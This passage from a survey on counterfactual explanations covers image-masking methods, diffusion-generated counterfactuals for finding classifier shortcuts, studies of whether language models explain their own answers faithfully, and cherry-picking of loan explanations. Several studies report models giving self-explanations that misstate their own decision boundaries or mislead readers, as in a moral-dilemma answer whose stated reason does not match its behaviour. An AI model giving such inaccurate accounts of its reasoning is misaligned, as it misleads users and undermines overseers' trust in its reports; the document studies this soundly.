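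In 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, MultEX found more than one separate region that explained ResNet50's label. The most common number was three. ResNet50 gives some of these regions the label with very low confidence. When each region had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, 48% of the photographs had more than one.

ResNet50 labels one photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the three regions include part of the racket, and each gets the label with a confidence of about 0.23. The third is a piece of the player's shorts, which gets the label with a slightly higher confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the first two regions would conclude that the network recognises rackets.

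### From the label to the confidence

Kelly and Chockler extended ReX to two more kinds of pixel set. Masking a contrastive pixel set in the original photograph changes the label. This definition is stricter than the general one, which lets the features take any values, including those of a faint adversarial pattern. A complete set gives the original label when only its pixels are visible and changes the label when only they are masked. To find a complete set, the algorithm goes down the ranking, uncovering each pixel in a blank image while masking the same pixel in the photograph, and stops when both conditions hold. Kelly and Chockler call a complete set 1-complete if its pixels alone also give the same confidence as the whole photograph.

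They tested three networks, ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T, on about 4,000 ImageNet photographs and on VOC2012 and ECSSD. Getting the label took an average of 2,173 pixels with ReX's ranking, about 4% of the image, and about 14% of the image with LIME's. Matching the original confidence took far more, about 53% with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. The large differences between the tools nearly disappear when the confidence has to match, probably because so much of each image has some effect on it.

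In one example, ResNet50 labels a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels gets the same label with a confidence of only 0.04, so it explains the label but not the original confidence. A label can rank first with such a low confidence because the network divides its confidence among a thousand labels. The complete set raises the confidence to about 0.76, higher than for the whole photograph, and masking that set changes the label to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, the algorithm has to add pixels until 82% of the image is visible.

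Adding pixels from the original photograph can even remove the label. In another photograph, the network labels a small set of pixels "ladybug", but adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both figures) changes the label to "eft", a young newt. The network labels the whole photograph "ladybug" again. If the small set provably fixed the output, adding pixels could not change the label. A ReX region is therefore not necessarily all the network needs, since it produces the label on a blank background but may not do so when more of the photograph is visible.

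### What the colour of the mask does

The explanation depends on the mask, because each run compares the photograph's pixels with the mask's. If a pixel already has the mask's colour, uncovering it changes nothing, so a minimal set never includes it. With a black mask, a minimal explanation of "zebra" could contain white stripes but no purely black ones. This doesn't mean that the network ignores black stripes, because those pixels are already black in the masked image. A white mask would exclude purely white stripes instead.

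The mask's colour can also determine whether a non-empty explanation exists. Chockler and colleagues note that if the network gives a fully masked image the same label as the photograph, the only explanation is the empty set. This could happen with a white mask and a label such as "snow". A mask also creates hard edges and flat areas that rarely occur in photographs, and the network's output may partly reflect these.

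Kelly and Chockler set every masked value to 0. In a raw image file 0 means black, but the standard preparation for these networks first subtracts the average colour of the training images, after which 0 means a mid-tone close to grey. Their definitions allow other masks, including a second photograph, but their experiments use only the constant 0. A useful check would be to repeat the search with several colours and keep the regions that appear each time. The explanation would need extra pixels only if different masks led to different regions.

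In one test, Chockler and colleagues placed black patches on ImageNet photographs without changing ResNet50's labels. About 97% of the pixels in ReX's explanations lay outside the patches, compared with 85% for Grad-CAM. If the mask was also black, ReX had an advantage, because masking a black patch would leave the image unchanged, so ReX would assign the patch no responsibility for the label.

### Generating a realistic alternative

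A region shows where the evidence is, but not how it would have to change to alter the network's decision. If the region is a mouth, the network could be responding to its shape, its colour or the teeth. To show the necessary change, researchers use generative models, which produce new images resembling their training images. A diffusion model, for example, learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a realistic picture step by step.

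The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), uses a diffusion model to keep its changes realistic. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the method works as follows:

1. Train a second network to imitate the classifier, but with smoother gradients.
2. Starting from the photograph, compute how to change it so that the second network's output moves towards the foil. Pass these gradients through the decoder of the diffusion model, which keeps the result close to realistic images.
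3. Restrict the change to one feature, such as the mouth, and repeat the small steps.
4. To find another counterfactual, lock the directions already used and search again, so that a different feature has to change.

Step 1 uses smoothing because the classifier's gradients can lead the search to adversarial examples that lie among realistic images. Smoothing removes many of these examples. Without it, the method's success rate at producing counterfactuals fell to about 2%.

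Checking validity requires running the original classifier on the new image, because the search follows only an imitation of that classifier. Sparsity is harder to measure. A generator can alter every pixel slightly while redrawing a face, so the number of changed pixels may be large even when only the mouth looks different. Delzer and Bender instead ask that each counterfactual modify a single concept. SCE's designers compared it with three other image methods on several criteria and report that it scored far higher on diversity, which they attribute to the locking in step 4. They chose both the criteria and the mechanisms meant to satisfy them, so a good score is partly to be expected.

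Part of the change may also come from the generator rather than the classifier. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour and sex are correlated. Suppose a classifier detects blond hair from colour alone, and we ask for a blond version of a dark-haired man. A generator trained on these photographs might also soften his jaw and add make-up, because these features usually accompany blond hair in its data. The new image is valid and realistic, but someone comparing it with the original would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on sex. Conversely, a generator that has never trained on images with watermarks may be unable to draw one, which would hide a classifier's dependence on watermarks.

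Checking validity and realism cannot reveal these errors. A better test would be to undo each visible change separately, as DiCE does with features, and run the classifier again. If it still outputs "blond" after we restore the man's jaw, the generator changed the jaw unnecessarily.

### Finding shortcuts

Delzer and Bender test whether such images help repair a classifier. A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

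For most of their tests, Delzer and Bender built the shortcut into the data. In one, a network had to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones, and every photograph had a watermark in the corner. In the balanced version, the watermark was bold in 98% of the smiling photographs and faint in 98% of the others. Among the 800 training images, eight smiling faces had a faint watermark and eight unsmiling ones had a bold one. Another dataset used images of tissue samples from two hospitals. The images differed in colour between the hospitals, and cancer was much more common in those from one of them. In a third dataset, size was a natural shortcut. The network had to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles from their layers of cells, but mature follicles also tend to be larger.

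If we ask for a smiling version of an unsmiling face, there are two kinds of valid answer, and both reverse the network's decision. A true counterfactual changes the mouth to a smile, while a false one leaves the mouth unchanged and makes the watermark bolder. The false one reveals that the network uses the watermark as a shortcut.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses the false counterfactuals to correct the network. It generates altured images with SCE, and a teacher checks whether the class has really changed. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but an unbiased model can take that role in large experiments. If the teacher finds that the class hasn't changed, CFKD adds the image to the training data under its original label, so the network trains on more unsmiling faces with bold watermarks. The share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts also measures progress.

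Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other correction methods, all starting from the same flawed networks. They scored each network by its average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, so that relying on the cue would not raise the score. CFKD improved the networks most consistently. The other methods require information about which training images contain the cue, and a technique meant to identify those images by grouping heat maps performed poorly on complex cues and very small groups.

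This is evidence that generated counterfactuals are useful, but it is a limited test of whether they explain the network. Bender helped to develop both SCE and CFKD, so the comparison is not independent. All the tasks had only two classes, and the number of counterfactuals needed rises quickly with more classes, since each pair needs its own. Better accuracy after retraining also doesn't prove that the images explained the original network faithfully. For example, an unsmiling face with a bold watermark is a helpful training image even if the bolder watermark is an artifact of the generator.

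Masks can find some shortcuts with less effort than generated images, as in the example of the tennis player's shorts. They work best when the cue occupies a separate part of the image, like a watermark. The hospitals' colours cover the same pixels as the cells, so a mask can't separate the cue from the real evidence, but a generated image can change the colour without changing the cells.

### Small regions and small concepts

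One of Delzer and Bender's datasets contains 64 by 64 pixel images of a small red square on a plain background. The correct class depends on the brightness of the square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. A counterfactual that brightens the square changes few pixels, while one that brightens the background changes nearly all 4,096. Yet both change a single concept and can be described in one short sentence.

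| Change to an image | Pixels changed | What a person would have to say |
|---|---|---|
| Faint adversarial pattern | nearly all, very slightly | no short description |
| Masked tyre | a few per cent, completely | "without this tyre" |
| Bolder watermark | one corner | "with a bolder watermark" |
| Different colour cast | nearly all | "with a more purple tint" |

A percentage of pixels therefore measures how much of the image an explanation shows, which is only a rough guide to how much a person has to take in. It also depends on how the photographer framed the object. The same tyre covers four times as many pixels if the camera is half as far away, but the explanation is no more complicated.

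Counting concepts avoids this, but someone must decide what counts as a single concept. In another of the datasets, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's sex. Delzer and Bender point out that sex is the most complex of their cues, because judging it from a face involves features such as a beard, the hairstyle, the chin, the eyebrows and make-up. If an altered image changes all five, we could say it changes one concept or five, and we can't decide between these by counting pixels.

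## Counterfactual explanations that language models give of their own answers

A reader can usually see at a glance what an edited sentence changes, because words, unlike pixels, mean something by themselves. If a classifier labels a film review negative, and replacing "terrible" with "great" makes the label positive, the edited review already explains the label. Finding the edit is the hard part, because a word can't change by a small amount, as an income can, and even a short review has far more possible rewrites than a program could try.

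### Outside editors and self-generated counterfactuals

One approach uses an editor, a second program that proposes new versions of the text until the classifier gives one a different label. Two well-known editors date from 2021. MiCE (minimal contrastive editing) looks for a small edit that produces the contrasting label. Polyjuice, a version of the language model GPT-2, writes altered sentences for a chosen type of edit, as Hong and Roth explain in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

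Today's large language models need no separate editor, because the model that gave the answer can also write the edit, called a self-generated counterfactual. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. When a doctor asks what would have to be different, the model might reply that it would have predicted a low risk at a pressure of 110.

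A language model's counterfactual explanation of its own answer is generated text and may be false. One can check it by running the model on the edited input without the earlier question and answer in its context, since the first answer could influence the second. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), an early study that included self-generated counterfactuals, found that their faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

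Unlike the loan networks, language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers on different runs. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against treating the output of a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

### Edits that overshoot and edits that fall short

To tell whether an edit is minimal, we need to know the smallest edit that would have changed the model's answer, which nobody can compute for ordinary text. Mayne and colleagues therefore used three tables small enough to list in full. The income data covers 1,920 possible people, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. The house-price data covers 1,600 possible houses, described by floor area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The heart-disease data covers 1,936 possible patients, described by age, sex, blood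 pressure and cholesterol level.

A template turned each row into a short description. The model then predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000, whether the house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether the patient had heart disease. Running the model on every row gave its complete decision boundary, and therefore the nearest valid counterfactual for every instance.

The study uses Gower's distance, which expresses each feature's change as a share of its range and averages the shares. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is

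d(instance, model's edit) − d(instance, nearest valid edit).

Suppose a house has 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the nearest house that the model prices above $1.5 million differs only in having 6,000 square feet. Areas in the data run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so this change covers about 0.32 of the range, and averaging over the four features gives a distance of 0.08. If the model instead gives the largest house in the data as its counterfactual, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess distance is 0.56.

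OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price above the threshold. This answer is valid but doesn't show where the boundary lies, since anyone would expect such a house to be expensive. When the prompt did not ask for small changes, all of o3's counterfactuals were valid on all three datasets, with mean excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. Across the seven models in the study, only 2.9% of answers on average were the nearest valid edit.

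The researchers then told the models to make the smallest edit that would change the prediction, and explained in the prompt how they would measure distance. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36% because the edits now tended to stop short of the boundary. For o3, validity fell to around 40%, while the mean excess distance of its valid edits was at most 0.02. That distance looks better than it is because it covers only the valid edits, and a small edit is valid only if the instance was already close to the boundary.

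The table gives the share of answers that were the nearest valid edit when the prompt asked for minimal changes. The average is 14.9%.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5% | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9% | 11.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2% | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7% | 9.5% | 9.9% |
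| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| o3 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

More capable models were not clearly better at this. Gemma 2 27B, one of the weaker models, had the highest score on the income data. Asking the two DeepSeek models for a minimal edit made an exact answer less likely on that dataset. The 70B version's rate of exact answers fell from 19.7% to 4.2%.

Several simple explanations don't account for these failures. The same trade-off appeared when the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B three other distance functions and 20 rewordings of each prompt. They also reworded the income question 50 times to test whether the decision boundary was unstable, and 91.4% of Llama's invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording. Bad arithmetic can't fully explain the failures either. When asked to pick the nearest of four houses, the three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before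 they answer, were right at least 98% of the time, while the other four were right 58% to 72% of the time.

The reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1 70B suggests a better explanation. In the 30 examples Mayne and colleagues read, the model compared candidate houses correctly but treated the prediction as coming from another model that it couldn't examine. It never tried to predict its own answer. Instructing it to do so with a six-step plan raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in a separate context.

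This problem is manageable for someone who can rerun the model, because a program could start from the model's overly large edit and shrink it step by step, as DiCE does with its own results. Someone who only reads the reply cannot do this. They get either an obvious statement or a false one, and when they ask for a minimal change, it is false more often than not.

### Larger models change their own labels more often

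Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached a more hopeful result with ordinary text. They had ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, label film reviews as positive or negative and decide whether a statement follows from a passage. Each model labelled a text, edited it minimally to get the opposite label, and then labelled the edited text. Validity was measured by the flip rate, the share of edits that changed the label.

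The flip rate rose by an average of about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. On film reviews, averaged over three kinds of prompt, it went from 4% for the smallest LLaMA model to 89% for the largest. The increase levelled off at larger sizes. With the plainest prompt, the LLaMA models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters had flip rates of 3%, 44%, 80% and 82% on the reviews.

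This partly resolves the apparent conflict between the two studies. The open models that Mayne and colleagues tested have 27 to 70 billion parameters, a range where the flip rates in the newer study had mostly levelled off. Very small models may fail simply because they can't follow the instructions.

The two studies also mean different things by "minimal". Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text survives, using

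closeness = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text).

A closeness of 0.8 means that the edit left most of the text unchanged, but changing a single word might have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim that their edits are the smallest possible. One example in their prompts changes a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience into one that calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Measured by excess distance, this edit might be much larger than necessary.

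The tasks probably matter even more. A model can turn a negative review into a positive one just by knowing what positive reviews sound like, and a few words can move the text well past the decision boundary. But to find the smallest change in age that alters an income prediction, it has to predict where its own answers switch. A high flip rate on reviews is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. The plain prompt refers to "the classifier" without saying that this is the same model. Running each edit on a different model would be a useful control. If the label changed just as often, the edit would reflect what the label means rather than how this model decides.

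One prompt told the model first to list the words responsible for its label and then to change only words from that list. These edits were usually smaller, and more of them fell within passages that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the label less reliably. An edit can therefore be closer to a human explanation while describing the model less accurately. For the largest LLaMA model on film reviews, this prompt gave a closeness of 0.92 and a flip rate of 89%, compared with 0.86 and 96% when the model wrote its edit in the same conversation as its original answer.

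### Wordy explanations and the counterfactual test

Language models usually explain their answers in prose rather than with edited inputs, but researchers can still use counterfactuals to test these explanations. In the counterfactual test, which Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers insert a word into the input. The model's new explanation fails the test if the insertion changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention the word.

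Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give an example with Qwen 2.5 72B. The input describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the model has to decide whether the man is outdoors. It answered that the text didn't give enough information to tell. When the researchers added "greyish" before "building", it answered that he is outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour, which was the only change to the input.

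This test favours long explanations, as does any test that penalises only omissions. A model can always pass by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since that includes every inserted word, but readers can't learn from it which words mattered.

The remedy is to count false alarms too. Let H be the hit rate, the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanation mentions, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless insertions that it mentions. The counterfactual test looks only at H. Siegel and colleagues use the correlation between an insertion's changing the answer and the explanation's mentioning it. If k is the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of harmless ones, the score is

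√k · (H − F) / √[(kH + F)(k(1 − H) + 1 − F)].

A model that repeats the whole input has H = F, so it can't earn a positive score.

This score has a bias of its own, however. Suppose there is one answer-changing insertion for every ten harmless ones, so k = 0.1. A wordy explainer has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, which gives

0.316 × 0.4 / √(0.48 × 0.62) = 0.23.

In a test with 10 answer-changing and 100 harmless insertions, the wordy explainer mentions 48 of the inserted words, of which 8 changed the answer. A terse explainer mentions 9, of which 4 changed the answer, so it has a hit rate of 0.4, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a score of 0.37. If the two kinds of insertion are equally common, explainers with the same hit and false-alarm rates get nearly equal scores, 0.41 for the wordy one and 0.42 for the terse one.

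On one of the three datasets, only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer, so the correlation strongly favoured concise explanations. Although one could defend concision because most facts about a case are irrelevant and a reader's attention is limited, the share of insertions that change the answer is a poor basis for deciding how long explanations should be. It depends on which words the researchers insert, and they chose random adjectives and adverbs.

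Siegel and colleagues therefore propose F-AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mix. They ask a model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", where the middle level gives no instruction about length. Each level gives a point on a graph of H against F. They join the outermost points and the corners (0,0) and (1,1), then take the area underneath. A model whose explanations carry no information scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

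For a model with a single useful point on the graph, the area is 0.5 + (H − F)/2.

| Explainer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correlation, 1 to 10 | Correlation, equal numbers | F-AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Terse | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.675 |

A model that could give either explanation on request would score 0.76, more than either explainer alone. The measure therefore rewards a model for being able to adjust the length of its explanation to what the reader wants.

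Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions in each dataset. Within each family, larger models were more faithful, and all the measures improved as models became more accurate at the tasks. Instructions about length moved the models along the trade-off between hits and false alarms, but training models to follow instructions did not clearly improve the trade-off.

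The insertions were also odd, and the scoring checked only for the inserted word, so it would miss a paraphrase. The researchers point out that a model could score well by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs. The tasks were harmless common-sense questions, where a model has no incentive to hide why it gave its answer.

### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

A simulatability test measures whether seeing a model's explanation makes a reader better at predicting the model's answers to related inputs, so it doesn't rely on matching words. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied such a test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than any in the 2025 study of minimal edits. The models answered questions about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas, and explained each answer in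 ordinary prose. The related inputs were mostly real records that differed from the original in one or two features.

Five other language models acted as readers. They predicted each answer once without the explanation and once with it, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it gains 10 of the 30 available points, for a score of 33%. The explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, with scores from 11% to 37%.

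This is consistent with the earlier finding that models can't locate their own decision boundaries, because a prose explanation can be useful if it gets only the direction of a factor's effect right, while a minimal edit must also get the size of the change right. For example, an explanation that cites a patient's age as a risk factor helps a reader predict the model's answer for a much older patient, even if the model couldn't name the age at which its answer would change.

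Between 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five readers into making the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from the model's knowledge of itself by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the strongest models in each family, scores started at 30 to 36 and dropped by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. The drop was consistent, so self-explanations do seem to contain some extra information. But roughly nine tenths of the benefit came from information that a different model could also supply, such as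 which facts usually matter for heart disease.

All the readers in that study were language models, but Hong and Roth also tested people. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Over roughly 700 predictions, that is about 15 more correct ones, which could well be chance. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

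The explanations did not help people consistently, though Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently help both people and models. The follow-up questions came from seven methods, and people's accuracy fell slightly on questions from one method and didn't change on questions from another. The rise in confidence is more worrying, though part of it may come from seeing each question a second time. Volunteers sometimes switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a detail in the explanation that sounded relevant but wasn't.

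Model readers gained much more from the same kinds of explanation. Their accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that both answered, the model reader and the people agreed only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce agreement about half the time. So results with model readers, including the encouraging ones on newer models, can't replace results with people.

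### What a useful explanation contains

The same two researchers later compared forms of explanation, again with a model as the reader. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The models wrote some of the explanations themselves. Others listed the parts of the passage that most influenced the answer, which a separate method found by altering the passage and observing the output. The table shows how much each form of explanation increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

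| Explanation | Gain in percentage points, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and its key words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Model's short justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

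The shortest explanation, a single word, was useless, and the longest was the most helpful. But length alone doesn't explain how the explanations ranked. Adding key words to the quoted sentence reduced the gain for all three models. Rewording the evidence as one fluent sentence removed most of the benefit, perhaps because the reader needed the exact wording of the passage. Quoting three influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain only from 13.8 to 16.9 points, so most of the gain came from the first sentence.

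The success of step-by-step reasoning should also be interpreted with caution. In the researchers' earlier study, it was no better than a short justification. In one example from the later study, the model's reasoning already discusses the office that the second question asks about, so the reader may partly have been copying an answer. When GPT-5-mini used the Llama model's reasoning to predict the other two models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself, so much of the reasoning's value came from the information it contained about the passage.

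### Finding causes by editing prompts

Instead of relying on a model's account of itself, one can have another model run the experiments. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that does this for behaviour that occurs naturally, mostly in response to real users' prompts:

1. Run the target model 30 times on each of many prompts.
2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
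3. Have an investigating model edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, run the target again on each version, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code in which a function had two misleadingly named parameters, "max" and "min". The function didn't return numbers between a minimum and a maximum, and Gemma misstated its range in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 runs. This is a counterfactual explanation with a tiny edit. Its validity is measured by the change in how often the mistake occurs, which suits a model that answers partly at random.

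An investigation costs one or two dollars. To test other methods on questions with known answers, Karvonen and colleagues also turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the rate had changed by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it had changed by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read the target model's activations, which are the values of its internal units as it runs.

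None of the three tools improved the predictions for either target model, and the result held with two other models as judges. Members of the team had helped to develop two of the tools, so they had no obvious interest in this outcome. The tools often reported both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever that one caused the other. One tool explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims. That fits the difference between observing and intervening, because a list of what is active in a network doesn't show what would happen without that activity. Tools that alter activations might do better, but the researchers excluded them because altering the model comes close to running the experiment itself.

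They also used the claims to train models to predict how edits affect their own behaviour. Training on yes-or-no questions improved both of the models they trained, on new investigations and on a separate test with planted hints, where the question was whether removing a hint would change the model's answer. On the new investigations, the trained models performed nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the transcript.

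Training models to write open explanations gave weaker results. On the planted hints, the larger model improved from attributing its answers correctly 59% of the time to 68%, while the smaller one didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. To write an open explanation, a model has to find the edit as well as predict its effect, whereas a yes-or-no question supplies the edit. Models also failed at finding the edit when they generated their own counterfactuals.

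The better predictions don't seem to come from introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same records of the target's behaviour, it predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself. Self-explanations had a small advantage in the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, but the outside models in that study had no record of how the target behaved in other cases. A slight advantage from self-knowledge may disappear once another model has been trained on enough examples of the target's behaviour.

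Another kind of training rewards agreement between a model's statements about itself and its behaviour. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a small Llama model for general rules about which requests it would refuse, and rewarded rules that matched its responses. After training, a separate auditing model that used these rules predicted refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. The rules describe whole categories of requests rather than explaining single answers. The method can also keep the rules fixed and train the model to follow them. After this training, the model complied with far fewer harmful requests, and its failure rate on a standard safety test fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

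## Choosing among many equally short explanations

An explanation can have the fewest features possible and still be one of many that are just as short. Suppose a fourth lender counts yes-or-no qualifications and gives each the same weight. Fay lacks 20 of them and is three short of the number she needs, so any three would get her the loan. The number of ways to choose three from 20 is

(20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140.

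Fay's refusal therefore has 1,140 contrastive sets of three features each, and counting features gives no reason to prefer any one of them. Her sufficient sets also tie, because guaranteeing the refusal requires fixing 18 of the 20 missing qualifications, and there are 190 ways to choose those 18.

Ties also occur in trained models. In the tree experiments, the median number of closest worlds was 19. Counting them can be hard. Artelt and colleagues point out that counting the inputs that alter the output within a given number of changes is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. Most search programs return whichever explanation they reach first, and a different random seed may lead to a different explanation.

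### What a single explanation leaves out

Fay may find three of the qualifications easy to get and the other 17 out of reach. If the lender picks one of the 1,140 sets at random, the chance that it names those three is less than one in a thousand.

A distance measure breaks some ties, but it may not pick the explanation most useful to the applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that another year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income when scaled by one lender's data, and to $10,000 when scaled by a competitor's. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for a particular applicant. Suppose she could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job for six more months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, she should wait. If she needs the money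 now and can switch to a better-paid job, she may prefer the explanation about income.

What a good explanation contains also depends on how the applicant wants to use it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims at a different decision in future, from contestability, which means having enough information to demand that the lender revoke a past decision. Suppose either a slightly higher income or a different race would have reversed a refusal. The income explanation is easier to act on, but only the race explanation gives the applicant grounds for complaint. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations chosen for ease of change can hide such a dependence on race.

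US credit law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and in practice they list no more than four. One officially suggested method picks the features on which the applicant scored furthest below people who had barely passed, though these may be the ones she is least able to change.

### What several explanations cost

Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one. For Fay, seven explanations of three features each are enough to mention all 20 missing qualifications. But they would make it seem that she has only seven options, when she has 1,140. "Any three of these 20" is shorter and covers every option, although a real network rarely has such a simple rule.

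One can shorten a list of explanations by dropping any that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes this filter, and the explanations it keeps are called the Pareto front. Suppose a 25-year-old could get a loan by earning €40,000 more and being ten years older, by earning €55,000 more and being 35 years older, or just by being 45 years older. The second option changes the same two features as the first, but by more, so the filter drops it. The third stays because it changes only one feature. The filter removes none of Fay's explanations until she says which qualifications are hard to get.

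A longer list also reveals more of the model. Barocas and colleagues argue that enough explanations would eventually reveal all of it, which firms want to avoid. Cara, whose score is 3a + 4b − 10, could get her loan at (2, 1) or at (1, 1.75). Both points lie on the decision boundary, and two points determine a straight line. If the second lender tells her both points and she knows that its rule is linear, she can work out its decision for every other applicant.

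Huang and Grote suggest letting people test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times. Each reply is only yes or no, so it reveals less than a point on the boundary. A woman who suspects discrimination could resubmit her application with only her sex changed, but she has to know what to ask. Beretta (2026) presents a similar tool in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, in which people alter the features themselves, and argues that no fixed cost function can represent everyone's effort.

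### How the chooser can steer the recipient

Whoever selects the explanation has some power over the person who receives it. A lender that offers loans at several interest rates can choose which loan to explain. Barocas and colleagues note that the lender could choose the most profitable rate, and the applicant might never learn what a cheaper loan would have required. The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call such risks "explanation hacking".

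When explanations tie for shortest, the lender can easily choose one that suits it. If five of Fay's 20 missing qualifications would embarrass the lender, 455 of the 1,140 shortest explanations include none of them, so the lender can truthfully promise the shortest explanation without ever disclosing those five.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not come first in the provider's true ranking, which must include a rule for breaking ties. In one of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. She would get it if she earned €3,000 more and were a man, which is two changes, or if she earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and were a year older, which is three.

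A lender that ranks explanations by the number of changes has to report the first one. But it can look at both and then claim to rank by straight-line distance, with each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. The distances are 1.044 and 1.025, so the lender reports the second explanation, which doesn't mention the applicant's sex. This distance is a standard choice, and the applicant can't tell from the explanation that the lender chose it after seeing both.

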